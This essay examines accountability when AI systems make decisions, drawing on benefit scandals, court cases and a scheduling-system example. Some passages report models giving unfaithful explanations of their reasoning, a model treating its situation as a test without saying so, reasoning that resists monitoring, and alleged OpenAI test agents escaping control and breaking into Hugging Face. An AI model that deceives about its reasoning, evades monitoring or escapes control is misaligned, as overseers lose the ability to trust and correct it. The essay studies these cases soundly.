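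Language models make a similar mistake. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

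So it would be unfair to reject AI systems just because their explanations are unreliable. But the experiments on people mostly concern trivial choices, made quickly and for no particular reason. A manager who spent a week deciding to postpone work on a roof can probably say whether the inspector's report influenced the decision, and there will be emails to check the answer against.

The board can check an AI system's explanation in a way that no employer can check a person's. It can restore the system to its state before the decision and run it repeatedly with and without one fact. Suppose the system postpones the roof repair 90 times out of 100 when its records include a tenant's message that the leak has stopped, and 10 times out of 100 when they don't. Then the message made the difference, even if the system gives another reason. This test works only if somebody thinks to check the message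 and the board still has the old system and its records. If the board deletes the system when it replaces it, it destroys the best evidence of what happened.

Looking inside the model might avoid the need to guess. Anthropic's interpretability team works on this, but in December 2026 it announced that fully explaining models was no longer its main aim, because a complete account of their mechanisms had proved difficult (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic made the change partly because it worries that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported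 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

Anthropic has had more success translating parts of a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two programs together. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both programs for how closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated its situation as a test without saying so, and other methods supported the finding.

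That training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, is much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues for what he calls a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most of the individual units in even very large models. If he is right, the prospects are better than Anthropic's change of plan suggests, but knowing what each unit responds to still isn't enough to explain why one roof had to wait.

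The tenant needs a simpler explanation than any of these researchers are seeking. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, points out that information serves accountability only if its recipients can understand and use it. "The system relied on an out-of-date message, and nobody had told it to check" would be enough, and the board's own staff could establish that by checking the records and rerunning the system a few times.

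### Families still waiting after a cabinet resigned

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefit claims. It often demanded that they repay a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A parent who had received 10,000 euros and failed to pay 200 euros of her own share of the childcare costs could owe the full 10,000. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

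Automated risk scoring helped determine which families this happened to. From 2013, a program that learned from past cases gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those that scored highest. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials saw the score but not the reasons for it, so they couldn't tell parents why their applications had been flagged.

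But the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law, not the program, determined the size of the demands. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. Officials also selected many families without using the program. If the tax office had replaced the program with a fairer one, it would have selected families more fairly but still put them through the same ruinous procedure.

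Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years demanding an explanation from an organisation that didn't think it owed them one. Johnson argues that demands like these can create accountability where none exists, and here they did. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 under the title *Unprecedented Injustice*. That explanation led to the removal of the whole cabinet, which resigned on 15 January 2021.

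Mark Rutte, the prime minister, stayed on as caretaker. His party came first in the election that March, and in January 2022 he took office again, leading a coalition of the same four parties. Voters were entitled to keep him, and they were also judging his handling of the pandemic. But even if they had voted him out, somebody would still have had to work out what each family had lost.

That work is now nearly six years old and unfinished. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a government progress report, records that officials have completed almost all the full assessments of who was a victim. Many parents also have a claim for further losses, and the government wants to make them all an offer by the end of 2027. A foundation called SGH, one of the main routes for these claims, settles about 300 a month and needs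 to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At that pace, it would fall more than 5,600 claims short over the last fifteen months before the deadline. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, a set of questions to the government, the member of parliament Moinat (2026) cites a newspaper report that parents wait 180 days before the foundation takes up their claim.

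Part of the delay comes from the state's attempt to compensate parents quickly. It promised at least 30,000 euros to every parent it recognised as a victim, and it has recognised more than 40,000. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received this money wrongly. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about the wrongful payments, and the extra cases held up help for the real victims. The wrongful payments total at least 600 million euros, and the finance ministry is not reclaiming them. A slower check would have saved money, but it would also have made parents whom the state had falsely accused of fraud prove their innocence again.

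Some losses are hard to repair, however quickly the state acts. The authorities had taken children from some of the affected families into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised review of all those cases will not go ahead for now. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague found the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) ask the government about the ruling, which may matter to many other children.

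All of this depends on the Dutch state still holding the files and owing the money after its ministers change. If a change of cabinet had cancelled the state's debts, these families would have been left with nothing. A company that treats the removal of a bad system as the end of the matter leaves its tenants in much the same position.

### Resentment and the retribution gap

Money may not satisfy the tenant either, particularly if the roof went unrepaired because somebody didn't care. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson imagines someone treading on his hand. The pain may be the same whether the person does it by accident or out of contempt, but he would resent only the contempt. Strawson sees resentment as a response to ill will or indifference in another person's conduct. People feel indignation when the victim is someone else, and guilt when they are the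 wrongdoers.

An excuse changes what people take the conduct to have expressed. "He didn't see your hand" removes the resentment without implying that he is any less of a person. In other cases, such as a small child or someone in the grip of severe mental illness, people stop expecting ordinary goodwill and take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*, seeing someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson thought anybody could take this attitude towards an ordinary adult for a while, out of policy or exhaustion, but that nobody could live with other people that way all the time.

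On the replacement view, people take the objective attitude to everyone. The board asks only whether next winter will go better with this manager or another, as it would about a boiler. This seems right for software. Floridi and Sanders, whose work Lechterman discusses, hold that an AI system can't be responsible for wrongdoing because, like an animal, it lacks the relevant intentions, but that people can still hold it accountable by modifying or deleting it. If they are right, deleting it expresses no more resentment than scrapping a boiler.

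In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that when an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. He expects robots to cause more of this harm as they take over more decisions. A robot isn't a fitting target, and often its makers and owners won't be either, because they neither intended the harm nor were careless enough to deserve punishment. People will then want retribution that nobody deserves. Compensation doesn't close this gap, because an insurer can pay for a broken arm even when nobody deserves punishment for it.

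The step about makers and owners is the most open to doubt. Many failures happen because someone skipped a test or ignored a warning, and the retribution gap is often only a failure to look for that person. But the case Danaher has in mind does exist. Everyone involved might have tested the scheduling system with proper care, and the ceiling might still have come down.

One reply is that the gap is no loss. Jeremy Bentham called all punishment evil in itself, acceptable only if it prevents something worse, and Masley takes much the same view. On this view, if punishing a machine or an innocent engineer prevents nothing, people should stop wanting it. Danaher himself thinks the gap may give an opening to those who want the law to give up retribution. The reply is persuasive about suffering, because it is hard to see how making somebody else miserable helps the tenant's arm.

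But blame can help the victim without making anybody suffer. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues that a wrong nobody disowns continues to imply that the victim may be treated that way, and that resentment is a protest against this claim. Others who join the protest acknowledge that the victim deserved better. An official finding or a sincere apology can do the same. For many of the Dutch parents, a report that called their treatment an injustice took back an accusation of fraud, which payment alone could not have done.

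A new scheduling system does not provide this acknowledgement, because any apology it generates for its predecessor commits it to nothing. The board can apologise and mean it, since it chose the system and decided how much to check. So people can still get much of what they want from blame when the software is at fault, provided that a person or body with a real part in the decision is willing to take responsibility for it.

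### Scapegoats and accountability sinks

Danaher warned that people who can't find an appropriate target for punishment may punish someone who doesn't deserve it. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

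Federal investigators listed Vasquez's inattention first among the causes of the crash. They also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and that the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Madeleine Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares people in Vasquez's position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the rest, because they absorb the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A person who deserves some of the blame can also be given blame that belongs to others.

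Politicians can also use software as a scapegoat. When the pandemic stopped British pupils from sitting their exams in 2020, England's exams regulator used a formula that lowered almost 40 per cent of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. After protests, the government went back to the teachers' grades. Prime Minister Boris Johnson told a group of pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The formula had done roughly what ministers asked for, since the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had instructed the regulator to keep grades in line with earlier years. The head of the regulator resigned and Johnson removed the education department's most senior civil servant, but Williamson kept his post for another year.

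On the replacement view, everyone in that story who could be replaced was accountable. Ministers used replacement to draw attention away from their own instruction, which is even easier when they remove a formula, because a person could dispute the blame.

An organisation can also be set up so that anger never reaches a suitable target. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the writer Dan Davies calls such an arrangement an *accountability sink*. When an airline cancels a flight, for example, the passenger complains to a gate employee who is following a policy and has no power to change it. The people who wrote the policy will never meet the passenger. Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. The sink stops the complaint from reaching anyone who could change the policy.

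Davies does not think managers always build these sinks on purpose. A rule that spares gate staff from arguing over each case may be fair to everyone, and it becomes a sink only when people cannot appeal to anyone above it. The Dutch tax office had several sinks in a row, so blame could be passed from each one to the next. The program produced a score without reasons, the official followed a procedure based on the law, and a court confirmed that reading of the law.

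The airline can dismiss the employee at the gate this afternoon, but replacing her does nothing for the passenger, because her successor will apply the same policy. An AI system at the gate would be an even better accountability sink, because it would never get tired of the complaints and so would never tell managers that the policy is a disgrace.

### Officials who say no

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review in December 2025, the law professor Michael Livermore argues that officials in a free country should not always faithfully do what their principals want. Most theories of delegation, including the models of dismissal in this field, assume that agents should. Officials raise objections, ask for reasons, delay and sometimes disobey, and he thinks this friction protects the public from hasty or tyrannical orders. By contrast, he writes,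 "An algorithm will always salute sharply and carry out its orders."

Livermore starts with Albania, whose government has announced that an AI avatar will choose suppliers for public contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year. He accepts that this may be defensible, because corruption in Albanian procurement is a serious problem. He worries more about sentencing, disability benefits and other decisions in which an official may see something that the rules overlooked. He doesn't think putting a person in the process is enough, because workers who sit alone clicking "approve" have no one to argue with. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-scoring files without knowing the reasons for the scores were in nearly that position.

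The same scandal shows how little an objection may achieve. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote a memo arguing that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. But after the memo became public in 2020, it was much harder to claim that nobody could have known. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensating the parents.

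An official who refuses outright can be more effective, even if the principal can dismiss her. On 20 October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate burglary. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post, and the third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Nixon's power to replace people got him what he wanted by the end of the evening. But after two refusals in one night, the public could see that something was badly wrong. Within weeks Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and Congress had begun to consider impeachment.

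Refusal isn't always admirable. In 2015 Kim Davis, an elected county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences because same-sex couples had won the right to them. A public that relies on officials' consciences will get some like hers as well as some like Richardson's, and the power to remove officials is a sensible protection against those like hers. Government needs some of the friction Livermore describes, but not so much that it stops working, and he doesn't say how much.

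He also overstates how obedient software is. Commercial AI models routinely decline some requests because their developers trained them to. The important difference is how much a refusal hurts the principal. When Richardson refused, Nixon lost a respected attorney general and faced a public scandal. When a model refuses, the principal can try another model or train the refusals out of one that is openly available. In the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, the company itself refused, and the government still set about replacing the supplier.

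The number of independent decision-makers also matters. Suppose a city needs 100 officials to sign unlawful eviction orders, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 sign is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If 100 copies of one AI model do the signing instead, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is one that refuses such orders, the chance that every copy signs is 95 per cent. In the remaining cases every copy refuses, but the city can test the model in private beforehand and buy a different one if it refuses.

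So a principal who can easily replace its agent will tend, after several replacements, to end up with one that doesn't refuse, even if the principal doesn't intend this. A board that drops any system that questions an instruction, because questions slow the work down, will get the same result as a board that wants no questions asked.

An AI system can refuse an order without resisting being switched off. Richardson refused the order and then resigned, and a developer could train a system to do the same, so that people keep the power to stop it. But his resignation mattered because the newspapers reported it the next morning. If a scheduling system refuses to remove an elderly tenant's flat from the repair list, and the board replaces the system with one that complies, the tenant will find out only if someone outside the board can see the record of the refusal.

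## Who holds the power to replace, and what they answer for

A record of the refusal helps the tenant only if she can take it to somebody who has to act on it. She did not choose the scheduling system and cannot replace it. Benefit claimants, job applicants and people crossing the road in front of a driverless car are in the same position. Somebody else has the power to replace the system, and may be happy with it.

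### Those who delegate and those who live with the results

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe two models of who may hold the powerful to account. The right belongs to the people who gave them their power in the *delegation* model, and to the people their decisions affect in the *participation* model. In a national election these are mostly the same people, so a single vote can satisfy both models. At the World Bank they are different, so it can answer well to the governments that created it and badly to the people its decisions affect. The major financial powers control its board, and a senior official who badly antagonises the US government has to resign, as its chief economist Joseph Stiglitz did. Grant and Keohane regard this as the delegation model working as it should.

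Grant and Keohane identify seven kinds of accountability in world politics, and they list loss of office as a penalty in only two. Superiors can remove their subordinates, and states that supervise an international organisation can remove its head. The other five kinds work through funders, courts, markets, peers and public reputation. A claimant can go to a court or a newspaper without having the right to dismiss anyone. They also point out that many powerful bodies, including multinational companies, never received their power from anybody. People who look for accountability only where somebody has delegated a task will overlook what such companies owe to outsiders.

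Giving everyone affected the power to replace the decision-maker would not work either. Anyone who buys petrol could then demand a say at OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and taxpayers as well as claimants could demand a say over benefits software. A narrower right is easier to defend. If the software refuses someone's claim, that person can demand reasons and a correction without having a vote on which software the department buys.

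### How refusing valid claims can look like success

Suppose a government department tests two systems on the same 1,000 benefit claims, of which 700 are valid. System A pays 30 invalid claims and refuses 20 valid ones. System B pays 5 invalid claims and refuses 90 valid ones. The department's auditors count only payments on invalid claims, so the department replaces A with B, and its figures improve. On these claims, B makes 95 fewer payments than A, and 70 of those 95 were owed to people with valid claims.

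The department compared two systems on identical cases and chose the one that did better by the department's standard, as an owner of AI systems is supposed to do. If software can have a duty, System B also meets Fearon's conditions for accountability, because the department can drop it for bad performance. The 70 people who lost their payments had no part in setting the department's standard.

One reply is that the department chose the wrong standard, since the law determines who qualifies and the department has to follow it. Grant and Keohane's distinction between agents and trustees supports this. An agent in the narrow sense carries out the principal's wishes, while a *trustee* performs the duties of an office and may have to defy the people who granted it, as judges sometimes must. A benefits officer is partly a trustee. But if the department holds all the power to replace the decision-maker,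 it can choose a system that suits it over one that follows the law, and someone else has to notice when it does.

Australia's government did something similar with a real system, the Robodebt scheme, which Jasperse (2025) mentions in *Albania is Showing the Perils of Outsourcing Democracy to Algorithms*. The scheme demanded that welfare recipients repay debts they did not owe. For many people, the software averaged their yearly income from tax records over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would have an average of 1,000. The software would treat this person as having hidden 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits, even though they had truthfully reported earning nothing.

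Ministers had expected the scheme to save more than a billion dollars, so it seemed to be working well for them. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won. The government did not contest those decisions in a higher court, where a defeat would have threatened the whole scheme, and it kept pursuing other people. It conceded only in November 2019, in a test case, that it could not lawfully raise a debt this way. It later refunded or cancelled debts worth more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars.

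### Customers can leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (*exit*), or they can complain and press for improvement (*voice*). Replacing a decision-maker is a kind of exit for the principal. The department can leave its software supplier, but the claimant cannot leave the department, because no other office pays the benefit.

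A claimant can only give up her claim, which saves the department money and leaves it with one less complaint to answer. An airline, by contrast, loses money when a passenger goes to a competitor, so it has a reason to find out what went wrong.

Exit does not always help those who stay. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though they were losing business to lorries. The customers with the most to lose from poor service, who would have complained hardest, had already switched, and the railways could rely on public money to cover the loss. Similarly, a health service could keep using a poor AI system to set waiting lists if its richer patients paid for private care, because the remaining patients would have fewer influential allies when they complained.

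People who cannot leave depend more on voice, which needs somebody who is obliged to respond. An appeal body can overturn a refusal without replacing the system. It can also notice that 90 valid claims failed for the same reason, which no single claimant can see. The Australian tribunal decisions helped the people who appealed but did not change the policy, which shows the limit of appeals.

### Albania's virtual minister

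Livermore's Albanian example is a chatbot called Diella. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that it would be the minister for public procurement. According to Jasperse, he wanted tenders to be completely free of corruption. Diella had begun earlier that year as a guide to government services online. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that a state agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

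Companies bidding for public contracts and the taxpayers who fund those contracts are most directly affected. Jasperse wrote in October 2025, citing Deutsche Welle, that the government had disclosed nothing about Diella's training data, methods or performance. A company that loses a contract can contest the award, but it will struggle to prove that the software assessed its bid wrongly if it does not know what criteria the software used.

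Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. In its statement, which appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court held that AI cannot change the legal order of public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers.

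The court published its full decision a month later. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the virtual minister, Diella, is a program without legal capacity, so the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. The court regarded Diella as a tool for processing procurement data. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions.

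Diella was never legally a minister, so nobody has to dismiss it from office. The court found that the contested wording had a legal effect only on the prime minister. He can presumably have the program switched off, and parliament can remove him, but bidders have neither power.

The ruling helps bidders in one way, because an official who signs a bad contract should not be able to defend it by saying that Diella chose it. But the court also found that it had no power to review the decrees in the way the opposition wanted, so it did not examine how officials use the program. If they approve whatever it recommends, they will be legally responsible for decisions that the program is in effect making.

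On 25 September 2026 Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella partly to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). A week earlier, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) had reported that investigators were looking into an alleged scheme to rig tenders at the agency that developed it. The allegation shows why replacing a bribed minister with software may not be enough, though it doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella. People still control the software, so if the agency were corrupt, a second program from it would be no safer than the first.

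### When keeping a bad system makes its owner responsible

The Albanian court left responsibility with the people who use the tool. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned similarly in holding that the president answers for the officers he can dismiss. Both positions fit the idea that anyone who can replace a decision-maker becomes responsible for keeping that decision-maker. The power to replace would then be useful even to people who lack it, since they would know whom to hold responsible.

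The argument assumes that the holder of the power knew, or should have known, that the agent was doing harm, could have stopped it, and did not. It also assumes that stopping the agent would have been better than letting it continue, though people usually leave this premise unstated. If switching off the benefits software meant that thousands of people waited three months for money they needed for rent, a department might be right to keep a flawed system while it prepared a better one.

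The premise about knowledge is the hardest to apply. Suppose a supervisor has to approve 400 of the software's refusals in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. Reading the medical evidence properly takes 12 minutes, so she could check only 40. If one of the other 360 is wrong, she cannot know it, and it would be unfair to blame her as if she had studied the file.

But if she picks her 40 at random and finds 4 mistakes, about 36 of the other refusals are probably wrong too. Forty files are a small sample, so the true number could be much lower or higher, but she will have a better estimate by the end of the week, when she has checked 200. She will then know that the system regularly refuses valid claims, though not which of the unchecked refusals are wrong. Her responsibility is to report this, and perhaps to stop signing. If she can't switch off the software, the decision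 to keep it belongs to the director she reports to.

The director might say that nobody told him. That excuses him if the supervisor hid the problem. The excuse is much weaker if the director set the target of 400, because he left nobody time to find the problem and should have known about it. Similarly, a board that has become too dependent on its system to replace it may be unable to act today and still be responsible for having let its staff forget how to do the work.

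In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that human review often gives false reassurance. The reviewer sees only the end of a process in which other people have already decided what the system should aim for, which data it uses and how it weighs cost against fairness. His example is an imaginary city platform that gradually shifts investment towards well-off neighbourhoods and sends more police to places where the police already record more crime. No single decision is clearly wrong, and the system is working as designed. He uses the term *oversight fallacy* for attaching accountability to the visible results but not to the earlier choices that shaped them.

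This is a good objection to blaming the supervisor, but a weaker one to blaming the city, whose leaders chose the platform and let it set its own intermediate goals. Santoro wants them to set limits in advance and award the contract only to a supplier that shows how its system stays within them. The system is also easiest to replace at that stage, because nothing depends on it yet and the city can still buy another.

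### What the law asks of employers

Courts can make an employer pay for an employee's negligence under a rule called *vicarious liability*, but only for wrongs committed in the course of the work. If the manager of the flats drives carelessly and hits a cyclist, the company has to pay if the manager was on the way to a roof inspection, but not if the manager was on holiday. In an English case of 1834, the judge described a servant who was off on his own business as being on a "frolic of his own".

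*Negligent supervision* concerns the employer's own fault. A company that keeps a driver on the road after three drunken crashes may be liable for the fourth, because it knew of the danger and did nothing. American courts apply the same reasoning to employers who hire carelessly or keep an employee they should have removed. This reasoning is close to the argument about the power to replace, which also depends on someone knowing of a danger and failing to act.

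Vicarious liability depends mainly on control over how a person works, not on knowledge of the wrongdoing or the power to dismiss. The board can dismiss an independent plumber as easily as an employee, but it will not usually have to pay if the plumber runs somebody over. A company can therefore reduce its liability by giving up control, which is a poor incentive if the public wants somebody to supervise the work.

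AI systems fit awkwardly into these rules. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, an influential summary by legal experts, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, much as the Albanian court did, which prevents users from blaming the program. But an employer is normally vicariously liable only if an employee did wrong. Suppose a delivery company chooses a dispatcher with great care, and the dispatcher carelessly sends a lorry down a street closed for a children's race. The company pays for any injury. If the company had used well-tested software instead and it made the same mistake, the company might argue that it owes the victim nothing because no person was careless.

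In 2024, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed closing this gap by holding the people and companies that use AI to objective standards of conduct. A victim would not have to show what a program intended, and the company would have to answer for software that behaved worse than a reasonable dispatcher.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt draws on agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. He finds that familiar problems carry over to AI, including agents who know more than the people they act for and agents whose loyalty is in doubt. But he thinks the usual remedies of pay, monitoring and penalties may work badly on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. He wants new rules and technical tools that make AI agents visible to outsiders and settle who is liable for them.

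In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai observe that computer scientists have thought hard about getting an agent to do what its user wants, but much less about the people the agent deals with, for whom agency law has rules. If the board lets its scheduling system order work from builders and a builder reasonably relies on an order, the board may have to pay even if it had privately told the system to spend less, because the builder could not have known about the limit and the board could have enforced it.

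### The airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) tested a simple version of this problem. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page on the same website, the airline did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

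Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that the customer, Moffatt, did not have to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

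The case is small and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is useful because the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken care with something it provided to customers, not whether the chatbot could have a duty or deserve blame. Moffatt could not replace the chatbot and did not need to. Replacing it would not have repaid the several hundred dollars he had lost.

His case was also unusually easy to prove because he had kept a screenshot. A benefit claimant who receives only a one-line refusal has no comparable evidence of what the software got wrong.

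### If an AI system ran the company

In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, the law professor Robert Rhee (2026) considers what would have to change for an AI system to manage a whole firm. He starts from a manager's *fiduciary duty*, the high standard of conduct that the law demands of people who hold power over someone else's interests. He thinks no person or system should run a firm unless the law can impose such a duty on them and enforce it. An AI manager would therefore need legal personhood, which current law does not give it.

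Rhee would have the owners write fiduciary duties into a contract, keep certain decisions for themselves, monitor the AI system closely, and reserve the power to remove it. The owners might have to pay outsiders for harm, which would give them a reason to monitor. Removal relies on the other safeguards, since the contract defines what counts as bad management and monitoring lets the owners detect it.

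Liability also gives people who cannot dismiss the system some influence over those who can. Suppose proper monitoring costs 40,000 dollars a year and lowers the annual chance of a million-dollar accident from 6 per cent to 1 per cent, saving 50,000 dollars a year on average. Monitoring is worth its cost to the owners if their firm has to pay for accidents. If the victims bear the loss instead, the owners save nothing by monitoring and have only a moral reason to do it.

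The calculation changes again if the firm has only 200,000 dollars. It can't lose more than it has, so monitoring now saves it an average of 10,000 dollars a year, and it does better to skip monitoring and risk bankruptcy. Company law normally protects shareholders from paying the rest. Rhee recognises that the law must divide liability fairly between AI systems and owners. Unless the law also makes such firms hold enough money or insurance, owners could put a dangerous AI manager in charge of a company with almost no money and lose little when the company fails.

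### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could not dismiss those agents. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the attack and OpenAI's other conduct. He sued both OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that can appoint and replace the group's directors.

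The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint dismisses talk of rogue AI as a distraction from the company's own decisions.

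No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. If they are, they meet most of the premises, because OpenAI knew or should have known about the danger and could have stopped the tests it was running. It matters whether the company ignored a warning sign or missed it, since ignoring one is a choice, while missing one may mean that its monitoring system was too weak to show what its agents were doing. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, which would explain why it did not intervene earlier but also raises the question of why it had to hear from the victim.

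Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that since July the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other laboratories could help OpenAI, because what competitors do is some evidence of what is reasonable, but it could also hurt the company, because a problem that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. In 1932, an American court rejected common practice as a complete defence to negligence in a case about tugboats without radios that had lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible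 precaution.

The state is suing under California's law against unfair business practices and for *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights or safety of the community, rather than for negligence. It wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also seeks the return of money people lost and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted every user whom the company misled about safety, a million such users would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant.

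Replacing the agents would not settle the state's questions about the company's tests, monitoring and promises to the public, because all of these would carry over to the next model. The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by withholding details of the other incidents. OpenAI disputes this and says it has engaged constructively. If a regulator can't find out what happened, it can't tell whether a new model or safeguard has fixed the problem.

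It is easier to identify who is responsible in this case because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and controlled the tests. More often, one company develops a model, another adapts it, and a department uses it under a supervisor who has 72 seconds for each file. Each could have prevented some of the harm, and each can blame the others. A court can divide the damages among several defendants, but the victim first has to find out who they are and be able to afford to sue them.

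### Naming a person

Naming somebody in advance is one way to spare victims that search. Technology companies often give each project a *directly responsible individual*, a term that apparently began at Apple. Willison (2026), in *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, argues that an AI agent should never have this role because machines, unlike people, cannot take accountability for their actions. He cites the old IBM page in support.

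His conclusion is sensible even if you find the IBM maxim too simple. A claimant who knows which official answers for the benefits software can send her question to that person. The official has a reason to learn how the software works before anything goes wrong, and can't claim afterwards that it was somebody else's job.

One objection to naming a responsible person is that they may only absorb the blame, as Uber's safety driver took blame that partly belonged to the company. An organisation could make a junior official responsible for its AI system, give her no access to the system's records, and dismiss her when it fails. The power to replace would then work against accountability, because dismissing her would seem to address the failure while the system stayed the same and its owners faced no consequences.

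Avoiding this depends on what the named person can do. The supervisor with 400 files would be a bad choice. Her director would be a better one because he can change the target, pay for an independent check or suspend the software. If the named official needs someone else's permission to stop the system, that other person should probably be named instead.

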